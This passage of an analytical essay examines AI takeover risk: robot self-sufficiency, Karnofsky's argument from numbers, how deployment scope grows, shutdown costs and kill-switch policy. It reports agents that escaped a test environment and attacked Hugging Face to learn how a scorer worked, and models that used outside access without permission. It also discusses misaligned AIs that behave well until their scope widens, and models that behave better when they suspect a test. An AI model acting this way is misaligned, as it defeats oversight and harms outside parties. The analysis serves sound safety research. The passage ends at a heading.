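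Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test in simulation. Each model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But no model got even one item of laundry into a washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in the models' 90 combined attempts.

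Specialised robot models have also improved. Humanoids whose arms and hands were controlled by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted metal brackets into containers with 96% success on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). This was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google didn't publish the number of trials or the speed of the line. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in other tests, the model's success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, but reached only 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

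A success rate of 96% is impressive for a robot with people nearby, and poor for one without them. If it applies to each bracket and errors are independent, the chance of sorting 20 brackets without a mistake is:

0.96^20 ≈ 44%

Somebody has to find and fix the other mistakes. A self-sufficient AI would need robots that could do this and also correct any errors in their own repairs.

AI-controlled robots are also still slow and expensive to run. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground, which evaluates robot models, calculates that if the pace of improvement since September continues for a year, the best model will finish nine in ten, each in about three minutes and for $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would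 finish about a quarter. The faster projection relies on three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for much of the improvement in that period.

None of these tests measures how long a robot lasts before it breaks, and simulated robots don't wear out, so the tests do little to address Lee's worry about repairs.

### How many robots would it take?

Cotra suggests that if everyone agreed the robots were good enough, and factories doubled their output every year, we should extrapolate the trend as we do for solar panels. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots.

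Cotra estimated that companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If they make 10,000 in the first year and double production every year, the total after n years is:

total = 10,000 × (2^n − 1)

| Robots needed | Years to build them |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 |
| 10 million | 10 |
| 100 million | 14 |
| 1 billion | 17 |

Cotra talks about millions of bodies, so much of her disagreement with Lee could be about how many robots an AI civilisation needs. The growth rate of robot production also matters. If production quadrupled every year, factories could make a billion robots in about nine years.

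The table does not account for robots breaking. If each of 10 million robots needed a repair every week, as in Lee's example of the elbow motor, they would need 520 million repairs a year, and many of the robots would be occupied with repairing others. Lee allows for some trade-offs, and thinks that very cheap and reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after engineers had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

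He also expects companies to prefer simpler robots, bolted to the floor, with a person to carry parts and deal with breakdowns. They might automate 95% to 99% of a job this way and then expand production enormously. Such an industry could look almost fully automated and still fall short of adequacy, because production would stop if the people doing the remaining work left. So Lee would treat rapid growth in humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, while fast progress in other robots would worry him less.

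### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning, and much of this isn't in any textbook. AI Impacts makes a similar point about engineers who learn through apprenticeship.

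Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. Cotra adds that AIs may become good enough learners to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be very profitable, but isn't sure that automation is the way to get them. Lee's reason is that most of the routine work may already be automated, leaving the jobs that are hardest to explain.

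Lee's thought experiment is a powerful argument that an AI would not survive if everybody died tomorrow, but a much weaker one if the AI has worked beside the engineers for ten years, recording every fault and how they fixed it. Obscure suppliers may be a harder case because, as the debate's moderator Clara Collier pointed out, there is less incentive to train an AI on each of the thousands of components that chip factories and power stations rely on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover these, so her answer on tacit knowledge depends on that prediction being right.

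### How many people would an AI need?

AIs that lack good robots could use people instead. Cotra asked Lee to imagine workers wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras, who needed no special skills because an AI told them what to do at each step. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, if the workers tolerated it, though he hopes they wouldn't.

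Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers the AIs would need. Cotra thinks that with millions of robots, a few thousand people might be enough to do the remaining tasks. Lee thinks the total would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the tasks are scattered. If the AIs need a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

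Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She wants researchers to map every stage of AI production and track how this number falls, because whether AIs need a million people or a thousand matters greatly for takeover. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would have enormous bargaining power if they acted together. If AIs needed only a thousand people, a small number of willing or coerced workers might be enough. The number of people needed seems a better measure of danger than the date when AIs become fully self-sufficient, because most of the protection this dependence provides could disappear long before the number reached zero.

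### Could AIs do without robots altogether?

Cotra doesn't want to assume that AIs would need humanoid robots to become self-sufficient. Far more intelligent AIs might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria already copy themselves using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so this kind of self-replication is physically possible. If AIs could run on something similar, they wouldn't need today's mines and chip factories, and estimates based on robot production would be irrelevant.

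Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Ordinary manufacturing also has no equivalent to the way a human finger heals after a cut.

There is no good way to estimate the probability of this route, because it depends on technology nobody has invented. Cotra reasonably says that a very low estimate is hard to justify, but that isn't evidence for a high one. The AIs would also need laboratories to develop the technology, and somebody would have to give them access.

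### Karnofsky's case that AIs could win by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could defeat humanity by outnumbering us, even without superior intelligence. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

He assumes that AI reaches human level around 2036 and can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run:

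10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of AI work ≈ 300 million years

The developer could run about 300 million copies of the AI for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could find ways to run more cheaply, so their number might reach billions.

Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and he leaves the question of why they would to other essays. He argues that if they do coordinate, people aren't protected by the fact that rival companies and governments own them. People could try to switch off the servers, but he expects such a large population of AIs to find some way to protect itself and then build up enough resources to win.

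That last step is the weakest. The calculation shows how many AIs could exist, but they would all run on computers that people supplied with power and spare parts. A critic of the essay pointed out that training on this scale would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. The critic doubted that any organisation could quickly find useful work for hundreds of millions of new staff, especially where the work involved turning their ideas into physical products. Rival countries would also compete for chips and might soon have similar AIs of their own. Even so, the critic thought takeover was plausible and didn't depend on such huge numbers.

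Competition between countries could also give AIs much of the physical independence that Karnofsky's argument requires, without the AIs having to seize it. Governments that feared attack might build protected AI sites with their own power supplies, and might give AIs control of weapons and mines to gain an advantage.

Karnofsky and AI Impacts disagree less than they seem to. AI Impacts argues that an AI would be foolish to kill everyone while it still needed them. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement, which would still leave the AI with workers.

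### What dependence on people prevents

As long as AIs need human workers, they can't rule without those workers, and they couldn't outlive humanity for long. They could still cause human extinction by mistake, or because they didn't care about their own survival.

AIs could rule people while still depending on their labor. Slave owners relied on the people they enslaved for almost everything, yet slavery lasted for thousands of years. Each enslaved person could refuse to work, but faced terrible punishment for refusing alone. An AI that controlled food deliveries or police robots could put workers in a similar position long before it could replace miners. The order in which people automate jobs therefore matters, because AIs that could enforce commands but couldn't maintain a power grid would have a strong reason to keep people alive but very little reason to let them be free.

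Cotra likewise thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and keep robust control while still needing people for important physical work. The AIs could then order those workers to build the robots that would replace them. Needing human labor would only delay the point at which the AIs could do without humanity.

The delay is still valuable if people remain in charge during it. Mines, chip factories and millions of robots are hard to hide, so people should be able to see AI becoming self-sufficient and decide whether to let that continue. They are less likely to object if the robots also make goods cheaper and nobody is tracking how many human workers the AIs still need.

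## How an AI's scope grows after deployment

Companies and governments usually start a new AI on a small job and expand that job over several years, rather than giving it a whole industry at once. Its initial scope may therefore be a poor predictor of its eventual scope. People make many of these expansions deliberately, but others happen because an engineer makes a mistake or the AI acts beyond its permissions.

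### Two routes to a state of vulnerability

Growth in an AI's scope can lead to the "state of vulnerability" that Stix and colleagues warn about, where one malfunction or misaligned goal could be enough to cause a loss of control. They describe two routes to it. In the human-led route, people widen an AI's scope because they misjudge the system, accept more risk to make it more useful, or fear falling behind competitors. In the AI-led route, the AI gets past its limits, for example by using a flaw to reach resources nobody meant it to have.

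These routes call for different precautions, because a stronger sandbox won't stop a manager from approving wider permissions, and a cautious manager can't close a hole that nobody has noticed. The routes can also overlap, as when an AI persuades the manager to approve the permissions.

### Do most paths from there end in loss of control?

Stix and colleagues think so. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

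1. An AI in a state of vulnerability stays safe only if it never has a misaligned goal or a malfunction, which nobody can guarantee in advance.
2. As a precaution, we should therefore assume that loss of control will come, either at once or after a period in which it is "suspended".
3. Any change in the AI's abilities, job, connections or permissions changes the risk, so people have to roll the dice again each time.

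The conclusion that "the majority of pathways" end badly comes from a diagram of possible outcomes, but the number of branches doesn't show how likely each outcome is.

Stix and colleagues also set too high a standard for a safe AI. Most malfunctions, such as a garbled sentence, couldn't cause a loss of control even in a very powerful system. They show that some malfunction is likely, but they would need to show that a malfunction dangerous enough to cause one is likely.

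The paper defines suspended loss of control as a loss that will happen later, but the category also includes cases where safeguards are containing the AI, and the paper recommends keeping AI suspended permanently. If people can do that, this path doesn't end in loss of control. Planning for the worst is reasonable when nobody can prove an AI safe, but it isn't evidence that the worst will happen.

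The point about rolling the dice again is more useful. If the changes carry independent risks p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one loss of control after n changes is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose that every change carries a 1% risk. The total reaches 63% after 100 changes and over 99% after 500. But if the risk starts at 1% and each change is 10% less risky than the one before, the total never exceeds about 10%, however many changes people make. (These figures are invented.)

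Whether loss of control is nearly certain eventually depends on how the risk from each expansion of scope changes over time. Flying became much safer over several decades, even as airlines added flights, because investigators learned from each crash. AI could follow the same pattern if its failures are small enough to learn from. It might not, because the next permission often goes to a new, more capable system, and lessons from its predecessor may not apply.

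### Will people hand AI the keys?

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* makes the best-known case for the human-led route. One author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, wrote the essay in March 2025, and it doesn't represent the institute's official view. It argues that a superintelligent AI won't have to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically". The argument has three main premises:

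- People put the best available AI to the most uses.
- Firms that check every AI decision lose to firms that don't.
- Once people depend on an AI, removing it becomes too costly.

If all three hold, the system most able to harm humanity will probably be one that already runs much of the economy.

### Does the best system get the most uses?

The essay's evidence is mostly about how quickly people adopt AI that works. In 2016 Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40%. A saving like that soon becomes the standard everybody expects. Developers now routinely let models run code, and customers connect them to every tool and database they can. Early safety researchers had argued about how tightly developers would isolate an advanced AI, and assumed nobody would connect one to the open internet. AI also makes it cheaper to switch to a better AI, because it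 can convert the old data and software.

According to the essay, different models might remain best at different tasks. But every leading developer is trying to build one system that is best at everything, so this could change.

Developers don't always release their most capable systems widely, which is a bigger problem for the premise. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests.

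This is real but limited evidence that a company under intense competition can refuse to deploy a finished model. OpenAI gave up only a few weeks of sales, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also decided before any customer relied on GPT-6.1, when refusing to deploy is easiest.

### Two trading firms, and a third

The essay uses a hypothetical pair of investment firms with equally good AIs to show why people will stop checking AI decisions. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, the firm that doesn't check can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more.

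The essay predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves, because people will understand less of what it recommends. It compares us to a dog with an upset stomach, which couldn't imagine that the cure might involve a fungus from the Amazon and scalpels made of German steel. A plan to cure all cancers might look just as strange to us, and a company that insisted on understanding every step would have to turn it down.

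The example leaves out a third kind of firm, which limits what its AI can do but doesn't review trades. Suppose a normal trade earns $1,000 and one in 500,000 loses $300 million. Reviewers catch the disastrous trades but can examine only 5,000 trades a year. An automatic cap limits the loss on any trade to $1 million but blocks one good trade in 20 by mistake.

| Policy | Trades a year | Expected annual profit |
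|---|---|---|
| People review every trade | 5,000 | $5 million |
| No checks | 250,000 | $100 million |
| Automatic cap on losses | 237,500 | $237 million |

All of these numbers are invented. The firm without checks easily beats the firm with reviewers, as the essay predicts, but the firm with the cap beats both. Slow checks hurt a firm's ability to compete much more than do limits that software can enforce at full speed.

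On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and a rival took it over within a year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight for lacking adequate automatic controls, which the law requires of brokers with direct access to the market.

The cap is attractive because the firm pays for its own disasters. If other people bore the whole loss, the firm without checks would expect to earn $250 million and come out ahead. An AI takeover is closer to this second case, since nearly all the harm would fall on people outside the company that took the risk. A cap also needs a measure of loss that the AI can't distort. Traders can put a dollar limit on a bad trade, but nobody has a similar measure for a supply AI that is slowly making a country dependent on it.

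### Where people still decide

Law can remove the competitive advantage of skipping checks by requiring every competitor to do them. A drug company may use AI to design a medicine in a week, but it still has to test the medicine on patients before selling it. European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them.

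In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they did. But in 2025, US hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. This is partly because demand for scans grew and radiologists do more than read images. Law and liability also played a part, since regulators have cleared most imaging software only to assist a doctor, and the doctor usually remains liable for the diagnosis.

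These cases refute the strongest version of the essay's claim, that people immediately connect the best AI to anything useful. They are weaker evidence that people will keep real control. In Qazi and colleagues' experiment, doctors accepted planted errors even though they were legally and practically free to ignore the AI. Regulators can also hurry, as the FAA did when it expanded SMART before the planned evaluation was over.

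Law is also least effective where AI is developing fastest. No country requires a human to approve every change an AI makes to its successor's code, and a government that introduced such a rule would worry about rival countries without one.

### Why scope is easier to widen than to narrow

The essay's example of dependence is a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, then adopts an AI and starts to save 200. If somebody later proposed removing the AI, its staff would see 100 preventable deaths a week rather than a return to an acceptable past. With each better system, people would lose more by going back, so they keep widening AI's scope and rarely narrow it.

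When Thomas Edison died in 1931, US officials considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights instead. The essay argues that a country that wouldn't give up electricity for two minutes won't easily give up AI over a threat that experts disagree about.

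A tribute to an inventor is a poor test of what people will do in an emergency. In spring 2020, governments around the world closed schools and large parts of their economies within weeks, a far greater loss than two minutes of electricity. But hospitals were already filling with patients when they did so. The essay's argument is strongest where the AI is working well and the only sign of a problem is a worrying test result.

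The hospital could also go back to last year's AI, an option the example omits. That model might save 190 lives a week, ten fewer than the current one. Losing those ten lives would still be terrible, but much less so than giving up AI altogether. If the old model still works and doesn't have the same fault, dropping the current one is easier than it appears in the essay. Having this option does little to reduce dependence on AI in general.

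It seems very plausible that people will gradually expand an AI's scope after deployment, but less plausible that this process would be unstoppable. People have strong reasons to give AI more work, but they often keep limits that have few drawbacks or that also apply to all their competitors.

### When AI goes beyond its granted scope

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a mistake in the test made impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic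 scorer worked.

Some of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents' granted scope in this case was extremely narrow: they had a test to complete. Their effective scope included another company's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the breach as an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. A worst-case estimate based on the granted scope would have included, at most, some failed tests and wasted computing time.

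The breach also supports Christiano's argument that AIs can act together without sharing a long-term goal. Each agent had reason to want a way to cheat the scorer, and that was enough for hundreds of them to cooperate.

METR had good but incomplete access. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR's general account of events is probably sound, but the exact numbers could be somewhat off.

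Anthropic's models have also gone beyond their granted scope. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on a cybersecurity exercise with Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it didn't have to break out of a restricted environment, but it didn't have permission to use that access in this way.

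In other cases, people gave an AI more access than they realised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier search had missed it, so for about seven months the company would have been wrong about the scope of that test.

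These incidents don't fully fit either of Stix and colleagues' routes, because people opened the connection by mistake and the AI then used it. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although an automated scan had already missed one case.

None of these incidents looks like an attempt to take power. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which came out before the Hugging Face breach, found that agents routinely overreached on hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July agents were trying to pass a test. This distinction matters less for containment than it might seem, because a break-in compromises the company whatever the AI's goal.

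### How often do recent models reach outside a sandbox?

Anthropic has tested how its models behave in sandboxes they could escape. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside each sandbox would help with the task, but the instructions don't permit the model to leave.

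The newest models use credentials or files from outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to figures Pogorelec covered when Mythos 5.2 was released.

The same models can look quite different depending on what is measured. Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but made unjustified use of what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

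The rate of unjustified use is the better measure of misalignment, but the rate at which a model reaches outside its sandbox is more relevant to scope. If a model reaches outside in a quarter of cases and then usually behaves well, the sandbox isn't containing it, and the harm is limited only by the model's good behaviour.

When the researchers described the sandbox and its rules to the models, and told them to stop and report a problem, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. With two further safeguards, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so these rates aren't estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Instructions also work best on a model that is inclined to follow them, which a deployer can't assume of a seriously misaligned model.

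### Why good behaviour in a narrow scope is weak evidence

Suppose an air traffic AI has recommended routes for five years without a serious accident, and its operators are considering letting it send instructions directly to pilots. Its record gives them some reason to do so, since they would be foolish to go ahead if it had often recommended dangerous routes.

But the record reflects the managers' decisions as well as the AI's. If managers rejected one recommendation in 50, nobody knows what would have happened if aircraft had followed it. Mistakes also do less harm when an AI only advises, so people may not have noticed many of them. A route that wastes ten minutes looks like bad luck with the weather, but the same error of judgement could cause a collision if the AI were responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

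A wider scope also gives rare faults more chances to occur. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found certain problematic actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, a billion completions could still include up to 100,000 with such actions.

More data can solve these problems if the AI's faults show up at random, but not if the AI is waiting until it has wider scope to misbehave. A misaligned system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well while its scope was narrow, because misbehaviour would gain it little and might lead its developers to retrain it.

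Suppose we think that a new AI is 90% likely to be aligned, 5% likely to be careless and 5% likely to be patient. A careless AI misbehaves in 5% of tests, while a patient one behaves perfectly until it has a wide scope. After 100 tests without any misbehaviour, Bayes' rule gives:

| Type of AI | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 94.7% |
| Careless | 5% | 0.03% |
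| Patient | 5% | 5.3% |

The tests almost rule out carelessness but make patience slightly more likely than before. A thousand more clean tests would hardly change the last row. (The starting probabilities are invented.)

The incidents of 2026 suggest that current systems are much closer to careless than to patient. A patient AI wouldn't have attacked a well-known company over a test score. This is mildly encouraging, since testing is good at catching careless systems. But people mostly see the misbehaviour that AI fails to hide, so we can't use the incidents to estimate how common patient systems are.

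Tests can mislead us even if a model has no long-term plan, because it might behave better when it thinks somebody is watching. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

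XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested.

A rough calculation shows what the second explanation would require. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves at rate r. If it suspects a test in a fraction q of cases, the testers observe:

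observed rate = (1 − q) × r

With q at 43%, an observed rate of 3.1% would mean a true rate of about 5.4%, still far below 39%. To explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5, the model would have to suspect a test in about 92% of the sandbox scenarios. That is possible, because the 43% comes from a different set of tests and counts only cases where researchers could connect the suspicion to a particular choice. Better training probably explains some of the improvement, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

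Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one of several reasons to think that its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It also lists ways this inference could be wrong: a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, it might recognise tests more often than researchers think, or it might be misaligned only in certain contexts. A wider deployment scope is a new context, and it may be the first in which a misaligned model could gain by misbehaving.

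Operators can reduce the risk by widening an AI's scope in small steps and watching what happens after each one. This works well for careless faults, which should appear before they can do much harm. But a patient misaligned AI would behave well at every step until it had enough scope to resist correction. Before each step, operators therefore need to ask what the AI could do with the new permission if its good record were misleading.

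## Taking control back from an AI

Operators who have given an AI too much scope may want to take some of it back. They can do this by switching the AI off, replacing it, or running the system without it. How hard this is depends on who can order it, how long it takes, what it costs, and who or what takes over the AI's job.

| Deployment | Who can order withdrawal | How long it takes | What it costs | What runs the system afterwards |
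|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research sandbox | The laboratory | Minutes (estimate) | Some lost research time (estimate) | Nothing has to |
| US aviation | The FAA | 2.5 hours to clear the sky | $700 million a day (estimate) | Controllers and pilots, until every aircraft has landed |
| Electricity for 50 million people | Grid operators and the government | About 15 hours after a blackout | $7 billion a day without power (estimate) | Engineers working by hand, with help from neighbouring grids |
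| World logistics | No single authority | Months (estimate) | $32 billion a day (estimate) | Any dispatchers and rival systems that still exist |

The aviation cost is US airlines' yearly revenue, roughly $250 billion, divided by 365. The electricity cost uses the damage per person in GovAI's blackout scenario. The logistics cost is based on the assumption that losing the AI would cut world output by a tenth, and it leaves out deaths.

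The times for aviation and electricity come from the 2001 grounding and the Spanish blackout. People were running both systems then, so replacing an AI that had done the work for ten years could take much longer.

### Why an off switch is enough for the sandbox but not for world logistics

One researcher can stop a program in a sandbox without depriving anyone of anything important. Stopping it doesn't undo advice that people have already followed, but it keeps the program from giving more.

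An AI that ran world logistics would work for thousands of companies in many countries, so nobody would have the authority to switch all of it off. There might also be no single off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but that a very capable AI runs across many computers and cannot be shut down from one place.

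Even if every government agreed and every server stopped, deliveries would stop too, and shops could run out of fresh food within days.

The cost of withdrawal also affects how sure people need to be before they order it. Let p be the probability that the AI will do severe harm if it stays, H the size of that harm and C the cost of withdrawal. If withdrawal would prevent the harm completely, it is worthwhile when:

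p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose that a misaligned AI in the sandbox could do $10 million of harm and that switching it off costs $10,000. The laboratory should switch it off if the chance of harm is more than 0.1%, so a vague suspicion is enough. Now suppose that an AI running world logistics could do $10 trillion of harm, and that people need 90 days to replace it at $32 billion a day. Withdrawal would cost about $2.9 trillion, so governments would have to think the chance of harm was at least 29%. If they could restore supply in ten days, the threshold would fall to about 3%. (The harm figures and the sandbox cost are invented.)

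A patient misaligned AI would give people very little evidence that it was misaligned. Governments might never become 29% confident of this before it acted, but they could plausibly become 3% confident.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already forced one AI developer to withdraw models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone.

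The department ended the order on 30 June after the company added safeguards, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

This is good evidence that a government can get a company to withdraw a leading model quickly, but weak evidence about harder cases. Anthropic cooperated, customers could use other models in the meantime, and no country had put Mythos in control of its electricity grid.

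Representative Ted Lieu argues that officials had to improvise with a trade law that wasn't designed for AI emergencies and gave them no options between doing nothing and a shutdown. In July he and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to change this. It would cover AI that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned its company at least $500 million a year.

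These companies would have to be able to stop their systems and cut off users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as when an AI interferes with an instruction to shut down, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company could appeal, but would have to obey the order in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

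The bill covers stopping an AI much more thoroughly than replacing it. The Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move work to a backup or an earlier version, but wouldn't have to impose that requirement. The duties also fall on AI companies, not on the utilities that use their models. A lawful order could therefore shut down a utility's AI and leave the utility with nothing to run the grid with.

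### RAND's "robot insurgency" exercises

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to find out what US officials would want in an AI emergency. Each lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The scenario had two stages:

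1. A cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the advisers learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

In the first stage, participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help at once to stop it spreading. They couldn't do both, so they wanted a much faster way to find out who was behind an attack.

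Participants in every exercise also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything. They didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could switch them off, and they would have needed help from manufacturers, including some abroad. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, since a compromised robot might ignore a software command. Participants in two exercises worried that making so many products possible to switch off remotely could threaten security and civil rights.

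Their other priorities included backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a response plan written before the crisis. They disagreed about what the public should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others pointed out that people might need those machines for the recovery.

Many participants in RAND's exercises thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI. But in the scenario RAND wrote, the AI had already spread worldwide, so their view isn't independent evidence that people would lose. The exercises are more useful for showing what experienced officials would find missing. They don't show whether switches or backups would have changed the outcome, which RAND hoped to explore in later runs.

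Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, found a related gap in July 2025. AI companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance how staff should escalate an incident, and rehearse the process regularly. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

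### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an even worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world, could survive without human maintainers, and threatens people on a huge scale. He examines three measures the United States might take quickly and on its own.

The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses disable electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work against modern computers inside buildings. It could wreck electricity grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer adds that it would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with protected robots or backup copies might recover before people did.

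Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. It would also disrupt banks, emergency services and infrastructure, and require control over organisations in many countries. The AI would still exist afterwards, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

The third measure is to release specialised AI programs that use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, or that find and delete it. These would do less damage than the other measures, and Vermeer considers them somewhat more promising, but they are speculative. A program strong enough to defeat a rogue AI might also need so much independence that people would lose control of it too.

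Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His pessimism is convincing for an AI whose effective scope is already global, but much less so for one that runs a single country's air traffic from a few known data centres. He deliberately leaves out measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets.

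### Circuit breakers and escalation

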